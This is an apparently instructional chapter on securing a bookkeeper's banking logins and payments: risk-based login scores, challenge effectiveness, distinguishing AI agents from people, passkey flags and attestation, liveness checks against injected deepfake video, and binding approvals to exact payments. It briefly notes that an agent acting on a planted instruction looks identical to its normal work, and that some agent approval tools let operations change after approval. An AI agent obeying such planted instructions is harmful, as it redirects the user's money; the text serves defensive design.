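Session limits apply on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. With risk-based authentication, a service compares each login with the account's history and requires more proof only when the two differ widely. The bookkeeper usually logs in from the office at about nine, on the same laptop and browser. If someone enters her password at three in the morning on a new device abroad, the service can require a code from her phone or refuse the login.

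The service uses whatever signals it can observe without interrupting the user. The features in *AdaptAuth* (2025), a design for password logins, include the browser version, screen resolution, region, usual login hours, mouse movement and whether the user pasted the password. Some systems apply simple rules to such signals. *Trackly* (2026) describes the "impossible travel" rule, which flags two logins if the user would have had to travel faster than about 1,000 km/h to make both. For example, it would flag a login in Lisbon an hour after one in Warsaw, about 2,700 km away. A rule about one signal helps little when several signals are each slightly unusual, so many services combine them into a score.

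### How the score works

Large services don't disclose their methods, as Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, noted when they studied eight of them. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published a formula and tested it on logins at LinkedIn. It applies once somebody has entered the right password, and it compares how well an attack and a genuine login would each explain what the service sees:

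```
score = [p(A|x1) × p(x1) / p(x1|u,L)]
      × [p(A|x2) × p(x2) / p(x2|u,L)]
      × ...
      × p(u|A) / p(u|L)
```

Here u is the user, A means an attack, L means a legitimate login, and x1 and x2 are features of the login, such as its country and browser.

- **p(x1)** is the share of all logins at the service that have this feature.
- **p(x1|u,L)** is the share of this user's own legitimate logins that have it.
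- **p(A|x1)** is the chance that a login with this feature is an attack. Services estimate it from reputation data, such as lists of addresses that attackers have used.
- **p(u|A)** is the chance that an attack is aimed at this user. Without better information, a service can assume it is the same for everyone.
- **p(u|L)** is this user's share of all legitimate logins.

Suppose the service has no reputation data, and the bookkeeper logs in about as often as the average user. The reputation terms are the same for every login, the last fraction equals 1, and only the feature shares affect the score. A login arrives from a country that accounts for 2% of all logins but 0.1% of hers, which gives 2 / 0.1 = 20. Its browser accounts for 30% of all logins and 90% of hers, which gives 30 / 90 = 0.33. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 6.7. If her home country accounts for 60% of all logins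 and 99.9% of hers, an ordinary login from there with the same browser scores only 0.2.

Freeman and colleagues suggest two thresholds, so that the service accepts low scores, refuses high ones and asks for more proof in between. With illustrative thresholds of 2 and 100, the service would challenge the login that scored 6.7. A real service would choose its thresholds by scoring past logins and counting how many genuine users each threshold would interrupt.

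The last fraction penalises people who rarely log in. If everything else is the same, someone who logs in once a month scores about 20 times as high as someone who logs in every working day.

The formula would divide by zero when a login has a value the user has never shown before, because that value's share of her past logins is zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for values that have not occurred yet. If a user has logged in nine times from nine different addresses and the service allows for three unseen ones, each address, old or new, gets a probability of 1/12. They also give a new address more probability if it belongs to an internet provider or country the user has used before.

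The formula treats features as independent, although some browsers are more common on phone networks. It also assumes that attackers don't choose their address and browser to match the victim's. That is reasonable for an attacker trying a million leaked passwords, but not for one who has studied the victim.

### Tests at LinkedIn and Telenor

Freeman and colleagues built login histories from six months of LinkedIn data and tested the formula on the next six, using about 300,000 legitimate logins, one botnet attack and a set of hijacked accounts. They used only the IP address and the browser's user-agent string, and used labelled attacks to set the weight of each term. With a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate logins, the model caught 89% of the attacks. It caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the other takeovers, which had got past LinkedIn's existing defences. A simple rule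 that flagged any new country would have caught about 7% of those takeovers.

Even with good detection, nearly everyone who gets a challenge is a legitimate user. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, a system with these rates challenges about 1,000 legitimate users for each attack it catches, so services usually ask for more proof instead of blocking the login.

In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the same formula on a much larger dataset of 31.3 million login attempts, made over a year by 3.3 million users of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. They replayed the legitimate logins in order and counted how often the system would have challenged each user. They also simulated three kinds of attacker, all with the victim's password. A naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world, a VPN attacker appears to be in the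 victim's country, and a targeted attacker also imitates the victim's device and browser. The table shows the median number of logins per challenge for a user with twelve logins on record.

| Attackers caught | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No challenges | 12 | 12 |

Wiefling and colleagues are generous in concluding that the method rarely interrupts people. The average Telenor user logged in only 3.8 times during the year, and at that number of logins, a system that caught 99% of targeted attackers would challenge every second login. It would challenge daily users about every fourth time, and people who logged in weekly or less almost every time. The method therefore suits a bookkeeper who uses the bank every day, but not a director who logs in once a quarter.

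They also replayed 87 real account takeovers. The system could catch 78% of them while challenging a user with twelve past logins about one time in six. To catch 90%, it had to challenge every login, regardless of its risk score.

### What the challenge stops

Catching an attacker in these tests only means the service asks for more proof, and whether the attacker can supply it depends on the challenge. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured this at Google with more than 350,000 hijacking attempts, mostly from 2018. They identified the attackers from separate evidence, such as records of stolen passwords, then looked up which challenge each one received and whether it worked. They measured friction on samples of legitimate users. The last column covers people logging in from an unfamiliar device or network.

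| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases | 5% |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 65% |
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases | 77% |

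The questions that users found easiest were also easy for phishers, who can ask the same questions on a fake page. The figures for targeted attackers come from only 453 challenges, and the 50% figure has a margin of error of 20 points either way.

Few users failed because they got the answer wrong. Of those who tried to answer, 87% passed the phone prompt and 93% the text message. Those who didn't try gave up or looked for another method, perhaps often because they didn't have the phone with them. Some of the "users" may have been attackers, which would lower the pass rates. Overall, 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, and 97.3% of users got in within a week. A delay of several days may not matter for a personal email account, but it would for a bookkeeper with a payment due that afternoon. A company that relies on risk-based challenges should make sure its staff have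 a second way to pass them, such as a spare security key.

### When the context misleads

The login that scored 6.7 could be the bookkeeper travelling with her own laptop or a thief in that country who has copied her browser's description. Both logins would get the same score because the two features in the formula would be identical. If the thief uses a connection in the bookkeeper's home country instead, the score falls to 0.2 and the service lets the login through.

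Reputation data helps here, because even a careful attacker may use an address with a bad record. In the LinkedIn test, the model caught 74% of simulated phishers who copied the victim's browser and country. When Freeman and colleagues gave every address and browser the same reputation, it caught only 19%. An attacker who routes traffic through a home connection with a clean record could probably lower the detection rate to near that level. But poor reputation data can do harm. When Wiefling and colleagues counted how often each feature had appeared in failed logins, the system became worse at telling attackers from users. Attackers had probably chosen popular browsers, which made other people who used them look suspicious.

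A service can also measure how long a device takes to answer a message. A signal from another continent takes longer to arrive, even if the attacker hides their location with a VPN. Wiefling and colleagues found this delay promising as a check on location. To pass the check, an attacker has to find a device near the victim, which is more work than renting a VPN.

A service has no history to compare a new account's logins with, and Freeman and colleagues left such accounts out of their test. Wiefling and colleagues found that about eight recorded logins were enough to catch 99.5% of targeted attackers while challenging fewer than half of logins. Until an account has that many, a service that holds money should challenge every login.

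An attacker's device may also become part of the account's history after one successful login. Doerfler and colleagues report that Google's system did not challenge a phisher again after the first success. A service can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before treating a new device as familiar, and by removing the device from the history if the owner reports a break-in.

### What an agent does to the history

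Suppose the bookkeeper logs in at the office, and ten minutes later her agent logs in with her password from a data centre 6,000 kilometres away, implying a speed of 36,000 km/h. The agent may also work at night, paste text into forms and send requests faster than she could. Each of these would have been a reasonable warning sign when only people used the account.

If the service learns to accept this behaviour, its protection gets weaker. Suppose the agent's cloud network accounts for 1% of all logins, and accounted for 0.1% of the bookkeeper's logins before she had an agent. A login from that network then multiplied the score by 1% / 0.1%, or 10. Once the agent makes half the logins on her account, the factor drops to 1% / 50%, or 0.02. A thief who rents a server on the same network gets the same factor, which is 500 times lower than before. The bookkeeper's own browser also becomes less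 typical of the account, so the service may challenge her more often.

The agent should therefore have its own credential and history. Its behaviour may then be easier to predict than the bookkeeper's, since the agent might always use one network and only draft payments. A request from that credential to change a supplier's account number would stand out, whereas in a mixed history it could pass for the bookkeeper's work.

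### Telling agents from people

Some agents run on the user's own computer, so their IP address and browser can match hers exactly. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents, five of which ran on the user's computer. Each agent ran 1,000 trials on a test website, where it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. A classifier that used only technical details of the browser reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. One that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement reached 0.999.

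The agents clearly behaved differently from people. Several pasted text or filled in a field without pressing any keys. Those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys, while people typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

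Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added the timing of requests and the way each program sets up its connection. They identified six agents, people and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but this took a full visit. After three requests, the F1 score was only a little above 0.6, so reliable identification may come too late if the third request is a payment. Both studies also used agents that made no special effort to look human. A developer could add random pauses to an agent's typing, so near-perfect test results may not hold against somebody who wants to avoid detection.

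Honest automated agents can identify themselves by signing their requests. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, each agent signs with a private key. The service fetches the matching public key from a web address that the agent provides, so it can recognise the same agent next time. The draft states that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

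The minimum signature covers only the name of the site. Someone who captures one can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent that sends payment orders should therefore also sign the path and a digest of the content, so nobody can reuse its signature to pay someone else.

The bookkeeper is allowed to use an agent, so even when the bank knows that a request comes from one, it still has to find out whether she permitted this operation.

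### Signals during a session

Risk can also change after login. If a thief copies the bookkeeper's session cookie, her session may suddenly continue on another network and in a different browser. NIST calls the practice of watching for such changes "session monitoring." When a service detects possible fraud, it should require re-authentication, end the session or alert support staff. Monitoring data can reveal a lot about a person's habits, so NIST requires a privacy assessment of how it is collected and used.

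Often another organisation notices the problem first. The company's login service may learn that the bookkeeper has reported a stolen laptop, while the accounting service knows nothing about it and keeps its own session open. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, publishes the Shared Signals Framework to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

1. The accounting service subscribes to security events about its users.
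2. The login service learns of the stolen laptop and sends a signed notice that the user's session is no longer valid.
3. The accounting service checks the signature and finds the sessions that belong to that user.
4. It ends them, or requires fresh authentication before the next operation.

A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the notices for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets the company's security rules. Continuous access evaluation in general means that a service checks during a session whether access is still justified, without waiting for a token to expire.

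These signals cut a theft short only if somebody detects it. They have to apply to both the browser session and the agent's access tokens, or the agent will keep working after its owner has been locked out. Malware that works through the bookkeeper's own laptop may cause no change of address or device to report.

### Risk scores and the supplier account change

Under the fixed list of operations, the bookkeeper authenticates every time she adds a supplier or changes an account number, about 100 times a year. If the service challenged only the most suspicious 10% of these changes, she would avoid about 90 of those prompts. But if the score worked as well as it did at LinkedIn, an attacker who copied her browser and country would avoid a challenge about one time in four. A single success could let the attacker redirect every later payment to that supplier. That risk is too great to accept in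 order to remove fewer than two prompts a week.

The case for a fixed rule is stronger when the agent is sending the requests, because a request it sends because of a planted instruction has the same context as its ordinary work and gets the same low risk score.

Risk scores are more useful for the operations that have no prompt. Among the 24 small payments a week, for example, the service could use a score to pick out the one that comes from a new device. A score can also add a requirement to a fixed rule. If the bookkeeper passes the normal check for an account change but does so from a country she has never worked in, the service can hold the change until the director has phoned her. The score should only add requirements. If a low score could remove one, an attacker could avoid it by imitating the way she normally works well enough to get a low score.

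## Choosing what the person must do: a touch, a PIN or a biometric

Once the bank decides to ask the bookkeeper for fresh proof, it has to choose what she must do. With a passkey, it can accept just a touch on her security key, or also require a PIN or a fingerprint. A touch is quicker, but anyone who picks up the key can do it. One byte in the passkey's signed response shows the bank whether she only touched the key or also gave a PIN or fingerprint.

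### How a passkey login works

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, reached its third version, Level 3, on 25 August 2026. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes it. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the steps of a login, and fresh authentication before a payment works the same way:

1. The bank's server creates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes and stores a copy. It sends the challenge to the bank's web page, along with its site identifier (normally its domain name) and a setting for user verification.
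2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's origin into a short text called the client data. The origin is the start of the page's address, such as `https://pay.bank.example`. The browser fills it in itself, so a false page can't claim to be the bank.
3. The browser computes a hash of the client data, which is a short value that changes if any part of the text changes. It sends the hash and the site identifier to the authenticator.
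4. The authenticator looks for a passkey that belongs to exactly that identifier. If it has one, it waits for the bookkeeper to touch it and, if the bank wants verification, checks her PIN or fingerprint.
5. The authenticator puts together 37 bytes of its own, called the authenticator data, and signs them together with the hash.

```
authenticator data = SHA-256(site identifier)   32 bytes
                   + flags                       1 byte
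                   + counter                     4 bytes

signature = sign(authenticator data + SHA-256(client data))
```

The server then checks the response. Each check covers a different problem:

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The challenge is the one the server just sent | Someone replaying an old response |
| The origin is a page the bank expects | A false site, or a neglected part of the bank's own site |
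| The site identifier is the bank's | A response made for another service |
| The presence flag is set | Software using the passkey while nobody acts |
| The verification flag is set, if the bank requires it | A stranger using a device they picked up |
| The signature matches the stored public key | Changes to any of the data above |
| The counter is higher than last time | A copied key |

A drop in the counter is only a warning. If the server last received a count of 41 and now receives 38, two copies of the key may be in use, but a faulty device or responses arriving out of order could also explain the drop. Authenticators without a counter always send zero.

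The checks also rely on the bank's own page being free of malicious code. W3C warns that such code on a service's site can defeat all of WebAuthn's guarantees, because the browser then reports the correct origin for a request the attacker wrote.

### Reading the flags

The flags byte holds eight bits, numbered from 0. MDN's *Authenticator data*, a reference page for web developers, lists their meanings. Four of them matter for a login:

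- Bit 0 (value 1) is user presence. Somebody acted on the authenticator, usually by touching it.
- Bit 2 (value 4) is user verification. The authenticator checked a PIN, a biometric or something similar.
- Bit 3 (value 8) means that the private key may be copied to other devices.
- Bit 4 (value 16) means that a backup of the key currently exists.

Programmers usually write the byte in hexadecimal, with the prefix "0x". A reader can decode it by converting it to decimal and splitting the result into the values above.

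| Byte | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | 1 | Somebody touched the authenticator, which checked no PIN or biometric. The key stays on one device. |
| 0x05 | 4 + 1 | Somebody acted and passed a PIN or biometric check. The key stays on one device. |
| 0x1D | 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 | Somebody acted and passed a PIN or biometric check. The key has a backup and may be on several devices. |

A server has to test bit 2 by itself instead of comparing the whole byte with a number. One of W3C's test examples has the byte 0x19 (16 + 8 + 1), which means a backed-up passkey was used without verification. Accepting any value of 0x05 or higher would let it through, while accepting only 0x05 would reject the bookkeeper's verified 0x1D.

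### Requiring verification and checking that it happened

The bank can set user verification to one of three values. With "required", the browser must report an error if the authenticator can't verify the user. With "preferred", the default, the authenticator verifies the user if it can, but the login succeeds even if it can't. With "discouraged", the bank tells the browser to skip verification, for instance because the bank has just checked a password and wants to save the user a step.

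Under "preferred", a security key with no PIN set returns 0x01, and the bank accepts it. A developer who tests the page on a laptop with a fingerprint reader may never notice this, because the laptop always returns 0x05.

Setting the value to "required" protects nothing unless the server also checks the flags in the response, because the setting passes through a browser that an attacker may control. Suppose a thief has the bookkeeper's security key and a copy of her session cookie, but not her PIN. The thief changes "required" to "discouraged" in their own browser and touches the key. The response has a correct challenge, a correct origin and a valid signature, and its flags byte is 0x01. The server will accept this response unless it checks bit 2. The thief can't get past that check by changing 0x01 to 0x05, because the signature covers the flags.

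NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its guidelines, takes a more flexible approach to ordinary logins. Services request user verification as "preferred" and must check the flag that shows whether it happened. If it didn't, the service counts the passkey as one factor and asks for another, such as a password. This locks out fewer people whose devices can't check a PIN. For entering a new supplier account number, "required" is simpler and harder to get wrong.

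### The first verification and silent passkeys

The first time a key returns a signed verification flag, the person it verified may not be the account's owner. Suppose the bookkeeper registers a security key that has no PIN and uses it with her password. A thief who steals the key can set a PIN on it and enter that PIN at the bank's prompt, and the key will return 0x05 because it has checked a PIN.

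W3C therefore has the service record whether a passkey has ever set the verification flag. The service must not count the flag as a factor before then, or during the login in which it first appears. Before updating the record, the service should ask for another factor of similar strength. The bank can avoid the problem by requiring verification when the bookkeeper registers the key, because the record then shows from the start that the flag has been set.

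Level 3 also lets a website create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the user has already agreed to create one. A site might do this just after a password login, to move people to passkeys. If the browser can't run the presence and verification tests during the process, it must turn off both requirements, and the server skips its usual check of bit 0. The new passkey's flags may then show neither presence nor verification.

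This exception covers only creating a passkey, and logging in with one always takes a test of presence. Still, an intruder could use a new passkey to answer later prompts, so a service that creates passkeys silently should do so only right after a full login and should notify the owner. It shouldn't count the creation as fresh authentication for anything else.

### What verification does not show

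W3C describes user verification as evidence that the same user took part each time. The check doesn't identify a named person, and W3C treats everyone who shares an authenticator as one user. If the bookkeeper's husband has enrolled his fingerprint on her tablet, or a colleague knows her PIN, either of them can produce the same 0x05 that she does. The fingerprint stays on the device, so the bank can't check whose it is.

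The flag also doesn't distinguish a PIN from a biometric, which matters because the two fail in different ways. An optional WebAuthn extension can report the method, but a service can't count on every authenticator to support it.

A PIN can leak to anyone who watches the owner type it, but guessing it is harder. NIST requires PINs to have at least four characters and recommends six, and it requires the authenticator to be disabled after at most ten wrong entries in a row. Ten random guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. People don't choose PINs at random, so NIST also recommends blocking common ones such as 123456.

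Fingerprints and faces are harder than a PIN to steal by watching, but matching them is approximate. NIST bars voice matching and allows other biometric systems to accept at most one stranger in 10,000. At that limit, a thief who tries ten different fingers has about a one in 1,000 chance of a match, the same as with ten guesses at a four-digit PIN.

A biometric prompt usually offers a PIN as a fallback for people whose fingerprint won't scan, and NIST requires services to provide some alternative to biometrics. A thief who knows the PIN can use that fallback, so a fingerprint reader makes a device more convenient but no more secure against that thief. Apple's Stolen Device Protection is unusual in removing the fallback when the phone is away from familiar places.

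A face scan may also not show that the person meant to act, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while she is reading a message. Where a service needs evidence of intent, NIST therefore also requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button. NIST treats unlocking the phone as a separate step from using the passkey, so if the bookkeeper unlocked her phone a minute ago, she still has to present her face or PIN again, although it can be the same PIN.

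### Synced and device-bound passkeys

With a synced passkey, a cloud service copies the private key to the owner's other devices. A device-bound passkey stays in the phone, laptop or security key that created it. Synced passkeys are popular because people who lose a phone can still log in from a new one.

The cloud account then becomes a way to reach the key. Suppose an attacker takes over the bookkeeper's cloud account, perhaps by claiming to have lost the password, and adds their own phone. If the provider requires no further secret, the passkey syncs to that phone, and the attacker can unlock it with their own fingerprint. The bank receives 0x1D, just as it did before the takeover. The rule about first use doesn't help, because this passkey has already set the verification flag many times.

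Some providers also let users share a passkey with someone else. NIST tells public services to assume that people may share any synced passkey. A company has more control, because it can manage its employees' devices and stop keys from leaving them.

Synced passkeys can't reach AAL3, NIST's highest level, because their keys can be copied. At that level NIST also requires the person to act at every login and re-authentication. A hardware key that checks a PIN meets these requirements, and so can a touch-only hardware key combined with a password, provided the key has passed the necessary government testing.

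A service that wants only device-bound passkeys should refuse any with bit 3 set, which means the passkey can be backed up. This bit never changes during a passkey's life. Bit 4 shows only whether a backup exists now, so checking it instead would let through a passkey that returns 0x0D (8 + 4 + 1), which has no backup yet but could have one later.

A device-bound passkey exists on only one device, so losing that device can lock the owner out of the account. W3C advises services to let people register several passkeys and to encourage them to do so. The bookkeeper, for example, would register two security keys and keep one on her key ring and the other in the office safe.

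People can also use a phone to log in on a nearby laptop. The laptop shows a QR code, the phone scans it, and a Bluetooth signal confirms that the two are close, although NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres. This check stops an attacker in another country from connecting the bookkeeper's phone to the attacker's laptop, but not an attacker in the same building.

### Attestation

The authenticator sets all of these flags, and a program that imitates an authenticator can set them to any value. Yubico, which makes security keys, describes the flag for copyable keys as only a hint unless trusted attestation supports it.

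Attestation is evidence about the device that created a passkey. At registration, the authenticator signs the new public key with a separate key, typically from its manufacturer. The service checks that signature and identifies the model, which it can then look up in a catalogue such as the FIDO Metadata Service to see how the model protects keys. If the model is a hardware key that never releases its private keys and sets bit 2 only after checking a PIN, the bank has good reason to trust 0x05.

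Devices of the same model often share one attestation key so that websites can't use it to track a person. Attestation therefore usually identifies the model but not the individual device. W3C provides an "enterprise" variant for companies that want to accept only the particular security keys they handed out. Services have to request attestation because browsers withhold most of it by default.

It also can't show that the device belongs to the intended user. An attacker who controls the registration page could replace the bookkeeper's new public key with one from their own device of the same model. She would probably find out at her next login, because her key would fail unless the attacker interfered with that login too. Registering keys on a machine the company trusts makes the swap much harder.

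NIST recommends attestation for the government's own staff but tells public services not to turn people away for lack of it. Few consumer products offer attestation, and users who can't register a passkey may end up with text-message codes, which are less secure.

### Identity proofing and generated faces

Attestation covers the device, so a service relies on identity proofing to connect the passkey to a named person, usually when someone opens an account. The service checks an identity document and compares its photograph with the applicant's face. If the applicant is at home with a phone, the service also runs a liveness check to try to establish that a real person is in front of the camera.

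An attacker can defeat a liveness check in two main ways. In a presentation attack, they hold a photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, they feed a generated video directly into the software without using the camera. Security Magazine reports that liveness checks still work against presentation attacks, but that injected video bypasses the point where the checks operate.

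NIST recommends that tests of biometric logins show that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed. That is a reasonable target for a check that also requires the victim's phone, but it would be weak protection on its own, since an attacker could try again. The figure doesn't cover attacks that inject video.

The 2025 edition of the guidelines added controls against injection attacks and forged media, including deepfakes, and products have only begun to meet these requirements. In November 2025, Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reported that the face-verification company iProov had passed an independent laboratory's test against injected media, under a European standard. iProov said it was the first and only vendor with independent confirmation that it met NIST's new requirements. The certification doesn't measure how often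 new face generators get past the product in use, and the generators have kept improving since.

A company should therefore treat a remote liveness check in 2026 as one piece of evidence among several, and ask the vendor specifically about injected video. The check is also of limited use before each payment, because malware that controls the bookkeeper's phone may be able to supply the video too.

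The company has a better option for its own staff. The director knows the bookkeeper and can hand her a security key in person, then watch her register it, so the company doesn't need a camera check to confirm that her face is real.

### Comparing the methods

The table rates five methods on the four facts a gate can establish. The passkey ratings assume that the server makes all the checks described above.

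| Method | Presence | Identity | Recency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code, typed in | Fair | Weak: anyone who obtains the code | Fair: valid for minutes | None |
| Hardware key, touch only | Strong | Weak: anyone who holds the key | Strong | None |
| Synced passkey with PIN or biometric | Fair | Fair: anyone who shares the passkey or takes over the cloud account | Strong | None |
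| Device-bound passkey in a laptop, with PIN or biometric | Fair | Good: anyone enrolled on the laptop or who knows its PIN | Strong | None |
| Hardware key with PIN and attestation | Strong | Good: anyone who has the key and knows the PIN | Strong | None |

One-time codes rate poorly because an attacker can relay them from a fake site, and an agent that can read the bookkeeper's messages can enter them without her. Codes sent over the telephone network are also the only method that NIST classes as "restricted", so a service that uses them must warn users of the risk and offer an alternative.

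Passkeys in phones and laptops get only a fair rating for presence because the service often can't verify whether software alone could have produced the response. A hardware key rules this out by requiring someone to press a physical button.

None of these methods shows that the user agreed to a particular transaction. W3C describes the authenticator's signature as evidence of the user's consent to a specific transaction, such as a purchase, but a standard login response contains no payee or amount. A bank can tie the response to a payment by deriving the challenge from the payment details.

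The bookkeeper's best choice is a hardware key with a six-digit PIN for all 13 of her weekly prompts. The touch stops malware from approving a payment while she is away, and the PIN stops a colleague who finds the key in her laptop. Malware could record the PIN as she types it, but it would still need her touch. The company should check attestation when she registers the key, and the server should accept only responses with bits 0 and 2 set and bit 3 clear.

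Her morning login can use the laptop's fingerprint reader, because reading invoices carries little risk and the payment gate doesn't rely on that login. If the company can't supply hardware keys yet, a synced passkey with verification is still much better than typed codes. The company should then protect the cloud account that syncs the passkey at least as carefully as the bank account, and keep requiring the director's approval for every change to a supplier's account number.

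## Tying the approval to the exact operation

Even a hardware key with a PIN doesn't prove which payment the bookkeeper meant to approve. An ordinary passkey challenge is a random number not tied to the payment details, so if malware in her browser changes the account number on a 4,800-euro payment, her signature is equally valid for the altered payment.

In *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication*, Schneier (2012) discussed malware that waited until customers had logged in to their bank's real site, then moved their money and hid the transfers from them. He proposed authenticating the transaction instead of the person.

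### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

EU law has applied that idea to online payments for years, under the name dynamic linking. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets four conditions. They refer to an authentication code, which can be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
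- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank accepts only a code that matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information it displays to the payer against tampering, and it may accept each code only once.

The regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. Some code generators only have number keys, so the European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers questions about these rules, had to decide whether a code could leave out the letters in an account number. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* accepts a code based on a meaningful part of the account number, or on none of it, if the bank meets the four conditions another way. For example, a bank could send the bookkeeper a random code and record in its database which payment the code belongs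 to. That can satisfy the law, but in a dispute she would have to trust the bank's database. If she signs the full payment details with her own key, anyone with her public key can check what she signed.

For a batch of payments, the code has to cover the total and the payees. Suppose the bookkeeper approves 4,800 euros to a printer and 900 euros to a cleaner. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code that covers only those would still be valid. A bank that wants to prevent this has to include each payee's amount in what she signs.

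Article 5 covers only payments, so it doesn't apply when someone changes a supplier's account number in the accounting service. The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national authority considers them equally secure. A company should therefore ask its bank whether dynamic linking applies to its payments.

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps dynamic linking for remote payments, including those made through a payment initiation service, a licensed company that submits orders to the bank on a customer's behalf. An agent that uses such a service would therefore still trigger the requirement. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). In early November, the text still needed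 a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication.

The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months after that. If it is published in January 2027, banks will have to comply from October or November 2028. The EBA has a year from entry into force to draft the detailed standards, so the technical conditions may still change.

### Binding a passkey to one payment

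Binding a passkey's signature to a payment takes five steps:

1. The bank writes the payment in one fixed format, called a canonical form.
2. It adds a one-time random number (a nonce) and an expiry time, and stores the result.
3. It hashes the stored record with SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 32 bytes. This hash, or digest, becomes the passkey challenge.
4. The bookkeeper reads the details and approves them with her passkey, whose signature covers the challenge.
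5. The bank hashes the stored record again and compares the result with the challenge she signed. If they match, the other passkey checks pass and the record hasn't expired, the bank marks it as used and pays exactly what it contains.

For the 4,800-euro payment, the stored record could look like this, with sample account numbers and line breaks added for reading:

```
{"amount_cents":480000,
 "currency":"EUR",
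 "expires":"2026-12-07T10:07:00Z",
 "from":"DE02120300000000202051",
 "nonce":"9b1f4c07e2a85d36c0714fe8ab52d963",
 "operation":"pay",
 "payee":"Keller Print",
 "to":"DE89370400440532013000"}

challenge = SHA-256(record)
```

If the last digit of the payee's account changes from 0 to 1, about half of the digest's 256 bits change too. The old signature covers the old digest, so it can't approve the new record. What the bank notices depends on when the digit changes:

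| When the digit changes | Result |
|---|---|
| After approval, in a request to carry out the payment | The request's digest differs from the approved one, and the bank refuses it |
| After approval, in the bank's stored record | The record's digest no longer matches the signed challenge, and the bank doesn't pay |
| Before the bank stores the record | Everything matches, and the bookkeeper's approval covers the wrong account |

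In the third case, only the bookkeeper can spot the change, and only if she sees the account number the bank actually stored.

The canonical form matters because "4800", "4800.00" and "4.800,00" can all mean the same amount but have different digests. A published standard, RFC 8785, fixes the field order, spacing and number format. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examines a Microsoft toolkit that writes fractional numbers as Python does. Three of the paper's five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checking program written in another language. This kind of error stops a genuine payment but does not let a false approval through. Storing the amount as a whole number of cents avoids it.

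The fields also need names. If a bank joined only the amount and the invoice number, an amount of 4800 with invoice 12 and an amount of 48001 with invoice 2 would both give "480012". One signature would be valid for both payments.

The nonce makes each challenge unpredictable, even if an attacker knows every detail of the payment. It also gives two identical payments different digests, so the bookkeeper's approval of this month's rent can't approve next month's. The expiry stops anyone from using an old approval days later. Two copies of the same request could still arrive at the same time, so the bank has to check the record and mark it as used in one indivisible step, as it does with running totals.

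Some software for running AI agents doesn't ensure that the operation it executes is the one the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure this in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, another program or someone with access to the paused task could change the operation between approval and execution. Their own design stores the operation before asking for approval and refuses a later request whose details differ.

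The same method works for operations that aren't payments. For a change to a supplier's account number, the record should contain the supplier, the old number and the new one. The old number lets the service reject the approval if somebody else has changed it in the meantime.

### Who draws the screen

Most passkey authenticators don't show the details they sign. A security key without a screen receives a hash, and a phone or laptop usually shows only the name of the site. When an authenticator has no screen, W3C leaves prompts to the browser or operating system. The bookkeeper therefore relies on the bank's page to show the amount and payee, and on the browser to display that page correctly.

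Kodathala and colleagues make the same distinction in a formal proof of their design. The signature proves that a person's key signed a particular digest. To conclude that the person also saw the matching details, one must assume that the page displayed them accurately.

The first version of WebAuthn, in 2019, tried to tie approvals to specific transactions with two optional extensions. A site could send a short text or an image, the authenticator would show it on its own screen, and the signed response would cover what was shown. The major browsers never adopted the extensions, and most security keys had no screen. The second version, in 2021, removed both extensions.

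Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, uses the phone as the trusted screen. A protected part of the phone, separate from Android, displays the message and waits for the owner to press a physical button. It then allows a key to sign the exact text and extra data such as a nonce. Malware in an ordinary app can't draw over the message or press the button. But phone makers can leave the feature out, and banks have to build it into their own Android apps, so it can't be the only method they offer.

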